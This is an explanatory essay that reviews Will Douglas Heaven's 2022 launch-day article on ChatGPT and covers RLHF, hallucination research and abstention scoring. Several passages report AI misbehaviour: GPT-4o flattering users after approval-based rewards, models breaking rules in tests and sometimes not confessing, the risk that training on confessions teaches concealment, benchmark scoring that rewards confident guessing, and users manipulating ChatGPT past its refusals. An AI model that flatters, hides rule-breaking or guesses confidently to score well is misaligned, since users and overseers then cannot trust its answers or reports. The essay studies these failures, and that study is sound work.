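# Will Douglas Heaven's launch-day article on ChatGPT and how its judgment held up

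## What did Heaven report on the day ChatGPT was released?

On 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed messages, as a free research preview. The magazine MIT Technology Review published an article about it the same day by Will Douglas Heaven, who had watched a demonstration the day before. Heaven described ChatGPT as the latest fix for GPT-3, OpenAI's well-known 2020 model. He wrote that it addressed some of GPT-3's faults but still made things up.

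Heaven is the magazine's senior editor for AI. He has a PhD in computer science from Imperial College London and was previously chief technology editor at New Scientist, according to his MIT Technology Review staff profile, *Will Douglas Heaven*.

### Language models before ChatGPT

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* likens the training to a repeated fill-in-the-blank guessing game. To write an answer, the model works out which words could plausibly come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, an opinion piece published soon after the release, said that such systems model how people use words, not how the world works. They are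 often right because language often mirrors the world. Their false or invented answers are just as fluent, and researchers call these hallucinations.

GPT-3 followed GPT-1 (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), with each model much bigger than the one before, according to Zong and Krishnamachari's *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022). OpenAI trained GPT-3 on around 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from scraped web pages, collections of books and Wikipedia. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2.

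Those last two figures come from Heaven's July 2020 review of GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. There was evidence for both halves of that title. One artist gave GPT-3 a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and got back a passable comic story about Twitter. A web developer adapted GPT-3 to turn plain descriptions, such as a button that looks like a watermelon, into working page layouts. But GPT-3 also produced sexist and racist text and made what Heaven called "ridiculous howlers". Heaven compared it to a vast scrapbook of snippets from the internet, glued together on demand, and warned that people are quick to see intelligence in anything that looks smart. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman said the hype had gone too far.

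More than two years later, a survey by Zong and Krishnamachari, dated five days after ChatGPT's release, still listed bias and incorrect answers among GPT-3's challenges. Attention had meanwhile moved to GPT-3's successor. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) describes rumors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference then under way in New Orleans, that details of GPT-4 would come out there. That Monday, OpenAI instead announced another model in the GPT-3 family, text-davinci-003, which it placed in a "GPT-3.5 series".

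The other recent news was the failure of Galactica, a language model for science that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had put online as a demonstration in mid-November. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta promoted it as a tool for summarising research, solving mathematical problems and writing encyclopedia articles. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) recounts that Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November, after three days and an outcry over false and sometimes offensive output, though the code stayed available. Heaven wrote in the opening of his report on the affair that Galactica "mindlessly spat out biased and incorrect nonsense", as quoted in The Signpost (2022), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors. Galactica produced an encyclopedia entry on Soviet bears in space, and it tended to support such claims with fake citations. Heaven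 therefore had a fresh example of what could go wrong when OpenAI showed him a new language model less than two weeks later.

### One article, two headlines

The launch-day article in MIT Technology Review first circulated under the headline *While everyone waits for GPT-4, OpenAI is still fixing its predecessor*. A blog that reposts items from Google News preserved it under that headline, with a time stamp from the first hours of 1 December. The article is better known as "ChatGPT is OpenAI's latest fix for GPT-3. It's slick but still spews nonsense." The earliest known use of this second headline is in the magazine's daily newsletter of 12 December, which listed the piece under the heading that ChatGPT doesn't always tell the truth (MIT Technology Review, 2022). The exact day the magazine changed the headline is uncertain.

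The earlier headline presents ChatGPT as maintenance work on an old model while the public waits for a new one, whereas the later headline is a verdict on ChatGPT itself. In the body of the article, Heaven applied the point about nonsense to the whole technology, writing, "All large language models spit out nonsense." He then explained how ChatGPT differed.

The repost misspells the name of John Schulman, the OpenAI scientist who ran the demonstration, as "Shulman". It is also probably missing a passage, because Heaven's statement that ChatGPT appears to address "some of these problems" comes directly after a list of the program's abilities, with no problems mentioned. His examples suggest what the problems were. One concerns a false premise about Christopher Columbus and another a request for help with bullying, which match the two complaints he had made about GPT-3 in 2020.

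### "Far from a full fix"

Heaven opened with the buzz around GPT-4, then introduced ChatGPT as a spin-off of GPT-3 designed for back-and-forth dialogue. That description was loose but fair, since OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that ChatGPT was built from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, and that series belonged to the GPT-3 family. Heaven credited the same post for his list of ChatGPT's new abilities: answering follow-up questions, admitting mistakes, challenging false premises and refusing improper requests.

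Heaven tried ChatGPT and found it "far from a full fix", which he wrote suggested that GPT-4 would not be one either. In particular, ChatGPT, like Galactica, "still makes stuff up". Schulman agreed: "We've made some progress on that problem, but it's far from solved." Others soon made the same comparison. The Scientific American piece, written by one of the researchers who had raised the alarm about Galactica, judged ChatGPT about as capable of similar nonsense and cited instant essays on adding wood chips to breakfast cereal.

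Heaven wrote that ChatGPT stood out because it could admit when it did not know what it was talking about. He supported this with a quote from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who told him, "You can say 'Are you sure?' and it will say 'Okay, maybe not.'" In Murati's example, however, the user raises the doubt first. Heaven did not distinguish between backing down when challenged and recognizing an error, though a program may be able to do the first without the second.

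He also wrote that ChatGPT, unlike most earlier models, refused questions on topics outside its training, and that it would not discuss events after 2021 or answer questions about individual people. He gave no source, and none of these claims appear in the launch post. The claim about individuals cannot be literally true, because in his own Columbus example ChatGPT answers a question about a named person. OpenAI described less consistent behavior in its list of limitations, writing that the model might claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly when the user rephrased the question slightly.

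Heaven then wrote that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT using feedback from people, as it had done with the earlier InstructGPT and as DeepMind had done with its chatbot Sparrow. His example of a practical use came from Schulman, who sometimes used the chatbot to find errors in computer code. "It's often a good first place to go when I have questions," Schulman said. He added that the first answer might not be exactly right, but that one could question it and get something better.

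### The diffusion-model demonstration

Heaven's account of the live demonstration is the part of the article that relies least on OpenAI. He wrote that ChatGPT "didn't shine" in it. When he asked about diffusion models, which he described as the technology behind the current boom in generative AI, ChatGPT replied with several paragraphs about diffusion in chemistry.

Diffusion in chemistry is the spreading of particles from where they are crowded to where they are sparse, as when a drop of ink clouds a glass of water. A diffusion model, named after this process, is a type of generator used mostly for images. Its developers add random speckle to a picture in small steps until only noise is left, and train a neural network to reverse the steps. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description. ChatGPT's reply may have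 been correct about diffusion in chemistry, but the question was about diffusion models.

Schulman typed a correction, saying he meant diffusion models in machine learning. ChatGPT replied with several more paragraphs. He squinted at the screen and said, "Okay, hmm. It's talking about something totally different."

Next he gave an example, asking about generative image models like DALL-E, OpenAI's own picture generator. This time ChatGPT addressed the right subject but got the facts wrong. "It's totally wrong," Schulman said. "It says DALL-E is a GAN." A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is an older kind of image generator that consists of two networks. The generator produces pictures and is trained to fool the discriminator, which is trained to tell them from real ones. DALL-E has never worked that way. The original version, from January 2021, assembled pictures piece by piece, much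 as a language model assembles sentences, and DALL-E 2, from April 2022, is a diffusion model.

On the fourth attempt, Schulman typed, "I've read that DALL-E is a diffusion model." ChatGPT corrected itself, "nailing it", in Heaven's words, but Schulman's message already contained the missing fact. Heaven wrote that pushing back on a model's answers works only if the user can spot the mistake, and that it fails on questions the user can't already answer.

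One exchange gives no idea of how often ChatGPT went wrong, and the question was a hard one. The word "diffusion" is ambiguous, and OpenAI had finished training the underlying model before DALL-E 2 came out, so its training data probably contained little text that called DALL-E a diffusion model. But Heaven picked the question himself, whereas OpenAI had picked the sample dialogues in its launch post, and one of the people who built the program was at the keyboard trying to help. The failures also fit weaknesses that OpenAI listed in the post. The company wrote that its models usually guess what a user means when they ought to ask, as ChatGPT did when it answered about chemistry, and that small changes in wording could change the answer. Heaven doesn't report ChatGPT expressing any doubt before Schulman corrected it.

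### What Heaven took from OpenAI

After the demonstration, Heaven explained why the flaw was hard to fix, again drawing on the launch post. OpenAI had written that there was "currently no source of truth" during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for better answers. Heaven made a broader claim, that there was no way to train a large language model to tell fact from fiction. He left out "currently" and extended a remark about one stage of training to all of training. His next point, that a more cautious model often declines questions it would have answered correctly, follows the post closely. Murati described the practical consequence. She told him that the models had real capabilities but that it was hard to know what was useful and what was not: "It's hard to trust their advice."

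Schulman told Heaven that OpenAI might upgrade ChatGPT within months with the abilities of WebGPT, another of its models, which could look things up on the web and cite sources. OpenAI also asked the public to try ChatGPT and report what did not work. Its launch post announced a contest for such reports, with prizes of up to $500 in credits for using OpenAI's models.

The text that survives in the repost quotes nobody outside OpenAI, which is unsurprising for a piece published on release day, when few outsiders had used the program. The demonstration is therefore the only evidence in the article that Heaven gathered himself, and his modest framing of ChatGPT as one more fix was close to the company's own. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Liam Fedus of OpenAI explained that ChatGPT started from the same language model as InstructGPT and used similar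 training with some conversational data added, so the team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

Heaven's last line, however, was his own: "if GPT-4 does arrive anytime soon, don't believe everything it tells you." OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4, and Heaven cited no information about it. He was extrapolating from ChatGPT, which still invented answers after two years of work on GPT-3, and he expected the next model to do the same.

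## Had human feedback made the model safer, as he reported?

Heaven wrote that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on feedback from people and that its answers were better than GPT-3's as a result. OpenAI's published measurements of the method support him on the usefulness of the answers, but much less firmly on their safety. His own evidence was two pairs of sample answers, and in both pairs the worse answer came from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

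### From demonstrations to a reward model

OpenAI's launch post outlined how the company applied the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the data it had collected for InstructGPT and trained a GPT-3.5 model to imitate the combined examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

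Trainers then chatted with the resulting bot. OpenAI picked one of the bot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. It used the rankings to train a reward model, a second program that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The launch post gives no formula, but it says that the methods were those of InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out in full. If the reward model scores two answers r_A and r_B, its predicted probability that a person prefers A is

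1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even chance that a person will prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the human rankings as well as they can. Rankings are an efficient form of data because ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

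In the last stage, which needs no people, the chatbot answers a prompt and the reward model scores the answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization, which Schulman had helped to devise in 2017, then shifts the chatbot toward answers that score higher. InstructGPT went through 256,000 such rounds on about 31,000 prompts. OpenAI also lowered the score by a penalty that grew as the model drifted away from its supervised version, because a model trained too hard on the score starts to give answers that score well only thanks to the reward model's mistakes.

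Heaven summarized this in a few sentences, saying that people "gave scores" to the model's output and that the scores went into the reinforcement learning. That is a fair summary for a news article, but it leaves out the reward model. In the final stage, the chatbot learns from the reward model's rough prediction of what people would like. InstructGPT's reward models picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time for labelers whose rankings were not in their training data, and the labelers themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. People may also like an answer for reasons other than its accuracy. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was long-winded partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

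Heaven added that human users had judged ChatGPT's responses better than those of the original GPT-3. The launch post reports no such test. The comparison OpenAI had published was for InstructGPT.

### What OpenAI had measured

Heaven had covered InstructGPT when it came out in January 2022. His headline, which Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives in a link, called the model "much better behaved" than its predecessor and said it "should be less toxic". He was right to hedge with "should be", but he was less careful in the launch-day article, where he described InstructGPT as a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to produce less toxic text. OpenAI had mainly wanted a model that followed instructions, and the drop in toxicity was small.

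For the InstructGPT experiment, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened partly for their ability to spot harmful text. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, and the rankings covered 33,000. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model. The contractors preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers added a few examples to GPT-3's prompt. They preferred even an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had much the same preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of its own trainers. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, and most comparisons had only one judge.

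OpenAI's post on the work, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives results for each stage of training, combined across model sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
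| Answers suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The first row covers tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. The rate of invention fell by more than half overall, but it fell only in the supervised stage and then more than doubled in the reinforcement stage. (Ouyang and colleagues put the final figure slightly higher, at 21%.) On this measure, optimizing against the reward model undid part of the improvement from imitation. OpenAI does not explain the rise in its post. One plausible cause is that the labelers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluation. A reward model fitted to their rankings could easily score a fuller answer above a strictly faithful one.

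Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods from models, point the other way. Supervised training did not improve the score, but reinforcement learning nearly doubled it. The size of that gain is doubtful, since Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the test's creators for pointing out that automatic scoring overstated it. When people did the scoring, the improvement was "small but significant". The paper also reports that, when told to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at doing so.

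Human feedback had made GPT-3 more obedient, which made it safer only for users who wanted safe output. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually did what the user asked, even when this could cause harm.

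There was still a good case for the method. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported that OpenAI had found InstructGPT so much less likely to go badly wrong that it made the model the default for all its paying customers. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment research, told Kahn that customers who tested it also much preferred it. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and it pleased users more than making the model 100 times larger did.

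### Columbus and John Doe

Heaven's two examples of improvement both come from the launch post. In his telling, when asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, GPT-3 answers that Columbus "was very excited to be here", while ChatGPT answers that he died in 1506. When asked how to bully John Doe, GPT-3 gives several suggestions, while ChatGPT replies that bullying is never OK.

OpenAI printed the same Columbus answers, almost word for word, but labeled the worse one InstructGPT. A fuller copy of the post, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022), also attributes the suggestions for bullying to InstructGPT. In a third pair, which Heaven did not use, InstructGPT writes a gory story that glorifies pain and ChatGPT declines to. OpenAI captioned the set as samples that "compare ChatGPT with InstructGPT and demonstrate safety mitigations for ChatGPT".

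Heaven's use of "GPT-3" for InstructGPT is an understandable slip, since InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3, as he wrote a few lines earlier. But most readers would have taken "GPT-3" to mean the 2020 model and concluded that human feedback had turned bad answers into good ones. In fact, the bad answers came from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF before it trained ChatGPT the same way.

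Ouyang and colleagues had already described both faults. To illustrate a false premise, they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 gave a rambling answer about the flavor of the awakened mind. InstructGPT wrote that some experts believed a sock helped the brain come out of its altered state, listed other theories, and only then stated that there was no hard evidence for any of them. Its answer was more polished than GPT-3's and arguably more misleading. The researchers suspected that too few of their training prompts contained false premises. They also suspected that the model hedged so much because they had told labelers to reward humility, and the reward model had learned to favor answers that sounded humble.

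InstructGPT's help with bullying was closer to a design decision. The researchers had let the model comply with harmful requests because they reasoned that the harm depends on how people use the output. For instance, a company might want toxic text to train a filter that detects it. The researchers planned to teach refusals in later versions.

ChatGPT's answers are better, as we would expect if OpenAI had since worked on both faults. The samples are therefore some evidence for a narrower claim than Heaven's, that OpenAI could direct human feedback at problems it had noticed. Even this is uncertain, because ChatGPT also started from a newer base model. OpenAI chose the samples to show off its safety work, so they don't show how often ChatGPT got such questions right. Heaven does not report asking ChatGPT either question himself, and the one test he describes in detail, the diffusion-model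 demonstration, went badly.

### Refusals in the first days

Heaven reported only the favorable half of OpenAI's account of refusals. He repeated that ChatGPT could reject inappropriate requests and added the bullying example. In the same post, OpenAI warned that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior". OpenAI also used a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content, and expected it to miss some and to flag harmless text by mistake. Heaven used other items from OpenAI's list of limitations but left this one out.

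Users soon confirmed the warning. Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* described ChatGPT as pretty good at avoiding controversy, but reported in launch week that people could manipulate it into giving problematic and even dangerous responses. The full headline of another early report, *OpenAI’s new chatbot can explain code and write sitcom scripts*, described it as "still easily tricked". These reports show that a determined user could get around the refusals, but they give no failure rate, and people who set out to break a chatbot are not typical users.

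OpenAI had already called reliable refusal "an important open research problem" when it released InstructGPT. Part of the difficulty is that being helpful and avoiding harm can conflict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, found that reward models trained mainly on judgments of helpfulness did much worse than chance when tested on judgments of harmlessness, and the reverse. A model that learns only to be helpful will therefore tend to favor complying with harmful requests, and one that learns only to avoid harm will tend to favor useless caution. Reward models trained on both kinds of judgment could learn both, which is the best evidence from that year that RLHF could produce sensible refusals.

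Someone still has to decide what the model should refuse. Fortune (2023) described OpenAI's July 2022 content guidelines for ChatGPT, which allow it to argue for using more fossil fuels. ChatGPT should not argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, though it may describe the arguments of historical people and movements. OpenAI revised the guidelines in December, using what it had learned from the launch, so the standard of safety was still changing when Heaven wrote.

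### Flattery and confessions

The weakness of training for approval became clear to ordinary users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI explained in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The model had done well in OpenAI's routine tests and users in trials seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off.

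Critics of RLHF can point out that people had rewarded the model's flattery because they enjoyed it, so the usual measurements missed the problem. Defenders can answer that the older reward signal had kept flattery down, and that OpenAI found the cause and reversed the change. Both are right, because RLHF improves whatever the feedback captures but can worsen what it leaves out, as was also true of InstructGPT.

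Heaven returned to the problem on 3 December 2025 with an article about an OpenAI experiment on a version of GPT-5. He now asked how to detect bad behavior that training had failed to remove. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, the researchers got a model to explain how it had carried out a task and, most of the time, to admit anything it had done wrong.

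The confession is a second output that follows the main answer. In it, according to Quartz, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, states whether it followed each one, and flags any guesses or rule-breaking. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the researchers compared this to an anonymous tip line on which the culprit can turn itself in and still keep the proceeds. Quartz reported that in tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke rules without confessing only about 4.4% of the time.

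The researchers kept the two rewards apart because, if OpenAI penalized whatever a model confessed, the model could raise its score by behaving better or by confessing less. Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* makes this point and warns that confessions may stop working if developers use them to train bad behavior away. The same problem applies to all training against visible faults. It casts doubt on ChatGPT's polite refusals of 2022, because trainers could mark down only the faults they noticed.

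In its post on confessions, OpenAI reported that models were more likely to fail to confess when they had broken an instruction out of confusion than when they had done so deliberately. Confessions are therefore least useful when the model has no sign that its answer is wrong, which may have been the case for many of ChatGPT's made-up answers.

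## Why did ChatGPT make things up, and could training stop it?

Heaven's strongest technical claim on launch day was that there is "no way to train" a large language model to tell fact from fiction. OpenAI had said only that fixing the problem was challenging, and gave three reasons. Later research supports Heaven's worry that users would miss a chatbot's errors. It also shows that "no way" was too strong, since training can teach a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, and in some subjects it can reward correct answers directly.

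### OpenAI's three reasons

OpenAI's first reason was that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. A trainer might compare two short biographies of an obscure chemist, one giving the birth year as 1841 and the other as 1847. Unless the trainer looks the year up, the ranking will depend on which biography reads better, and the reward model will learn to favor good prose. Heaven stretched this remark to cover all of training. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post summarizing a research paper of the same name, gives him some support by explaining that pretraining has no true-or-false labels either. In that first stage, when the model learns to predict the next word, it sees only examples of fluent text.

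OpenAI also warned in its launch post that a more cautious model declines questions it could have answered correctly, a point Heaven repeated. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, training it to decline them all would prevent about 40 false answers but also about 60 correct ones.

Heaven left out the remaining reason, which is that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the people who write sample answers for supervised fine-tuning rely on what they know themselves. If a trainer supplies the founding date of a village that never appeared in the model's training text, the model learns to state dates without any basis. If a trainer writes "I don't know" about a fact the model has seen many times, the model learns to withhold a good answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, cites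 an experiment in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. Supervised training may have worked so well on InstructGPT's summaries because the supplied text contained everything the answer needed.

### Can users catch the errors?

Heaven argued that follow-up questions correct a model only when the user can already spot the error. Schulman could correct the error in the diffusion-model demonstration because he knew what DALL-E was, but most people ask a chatbot about things they don't know.

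*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge a chatbot's answers. In the study, 301 people saw answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, people rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal probabilities ranked the correct answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

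In the multiple-choice part of the study, participants also gave their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they did slightly worse than the model, getting 33% of those questions right compared with its 39%. Few of the participants had expert knowledge, which is the situation Heaven had in mind.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect with 80 people who judged claims that other people had written to be deceptive. ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74% overall, about as much as passages from Wikipedia did and in less than half the time. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, readers judged only 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who judged the same claims without help. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted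 it because they knew nothing about the topic.

Participants in these two studies could not question the model further, so the results support Heaven's premise that people miss errors but do not directly test whether follow-up questions help. His argument also overlooks that a user who doesn't know the answer can still notice when a model contradicts itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, adding that it should answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Anyone could tell that at least two of those dates were wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies or when the model gave sources. Questioning can therefore expose a guess, though it may not supply the right answer.

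Asking the model whether it is sure, as Murati suggested, is less useful. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models are more confident in an answer when it is their own than when a user proposes it. For some wrong answers, a model's confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it was the model's own. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that human participants also overestimated their accuracy, but by about four percentage points, far less than any model of similar accuracy.

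### Named people and events after 2021

Heaven's report that ChatGPT would not answer questions about individual people did not hold up. *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* describes how ChatGPT included the law professor Jonathan Turley in a list of academics accused of sexual harassment and cited a 2018 Washington Post article that does not exist. Turley said he had never been accused of harassing a student. Microsoft's Bing, which used GPT-4, repeated the claim and cited an opinion piece in which Turley had complained about ChatGPT's made-up claim. ChatGPT also falsely said an Australian politician had served time in prison for bribery.

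These cases date from the spring of 2023, after OpenAI had updated ChatGPT, so they don't show exactly what the launch version would have done. But Heaven's own Columbus example already contradicted the claim. He may have seen ChatGPT decline a few questions about people and taken this for a rule.

His statement about events after 2021 is more plausible, since OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022. But the launch post mentions a filter for unsafe content and none for dates. A refusal to discuss recent events was probably learned like any other response, so rewording the question might have got around it.

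### "It's all hallucination"

Heaven gave a fuller explanation in June 2024, in MIT Technology Review's *Why does AI hallucinate?* He began with SARAH, a World Health Organization health chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and had listed nonexistent clinics in San Francisco. He wrote that language models are designed to make things up. They produce true and false sentences in the same way, one word at a time, rather than looking up stored answers. He therefore described all their output as hallucination, though people use the word only when they notice an error.

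This describes the process well and explains why false answers are as fluent as true ones, but not why a model gets Einstein's birthday right and Kalai's wrong. Heaven also argued that hallucinations cannot stop completely while models are probabilistic, and he compared the models to weighted dice. But chance is not the main problem. A program that always picks the highest-scoring word will give the same answer every time, and that answer can still be false. A program can also choose at random among several true sentences.

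Heaven also argued that people let their guard down as models become more accurate, which makes them more likely to miss an error. He mentioned studies but didn't name them. Si and colleagues found that participants mostly trusted an assistant that was usually right, which fits his argument, but their experiment did not compare more and less accurate versions. The effect would not necessarily leave users worse off. If a chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and its users catch half of the errors, they miss 10. If a better one gets two wrong and its users catch neither, they miss only two, though they may rely on those two more heavily.

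### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues explain which facts a model is likely to get wrong. They start with a pretrained model, before any human feedback, and use its probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

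Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training data at that threshold. For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining tends to make δ small too, so the minimum error rate depends mainly on the misclassification rate. If a model can tell valid statements from invalid ones no better than a coin toss for some class of facts, its misclassification rate is one half and the minimum error rate approaches 100%.

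Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays are arbitrary. For arbitrary facts, the researchers show that the error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that a large share of one-off facts suggests the data lack many others, just as a naturalist who has caught many species only once probably has many more still to find.

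In the researchers' example, 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, so a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some correction terms. With δ at zero, it gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for 100 million training examples, but less than 8% for one million. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, and errors in real data would probably raise the rate.

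The theory has limits. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework defines a "fact" as whatever the source documents contain, with no independent standard of truth. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version of the paper, says that follow-up experiments largely support the link with one-off facts. It also notes that models often invent references to books and articles, as ChatGPT did with the article about Turley, even though books and articles usually get many mentions. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such details.

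A finished product could still avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. It would be a very limited chatbot, but it disproves the strongest version of Heaven's claim. *New sources of inaccuracy* is closer to Heaven's view, arguing that hallucinations will persist as long as models work by predicting the next word.

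### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, since pretraining can give it a usable measure of its own uncertainty. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning, but less well afterwards. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations largely on the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

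If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right. On 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses will score about 10 points and give about 3,640 wrong answers, while one that always answers "I don't know" will score zero.

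The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty is 3, because it gains 0.2 points on average, but not when the penalty is 9, because it loses a full point.

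OpenAI's post compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model was slightly more accurate, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison and told both models to make their best guess, the newer model was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test was therefore due to abstaining, which suggests that OpenAI had made progress on the fault Heaven described.

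Caution still has the drawback that OpenAI described in 2022. In a further experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading models answer every SimpleQA question twice, check whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. The table shows the results per 100 questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
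|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every right answer lost. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a developer judged only on accuracy would not. The models stayed overconfident even when the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

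These experiments show what the scoring rules reward, but not how far the rules have shaped developers' decisions. Three of the paper's four authors did the work at OpenAI, which chooses its own training goals. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". Users may share the blame, since they rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, and some may prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal.

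### Answers that a program can check

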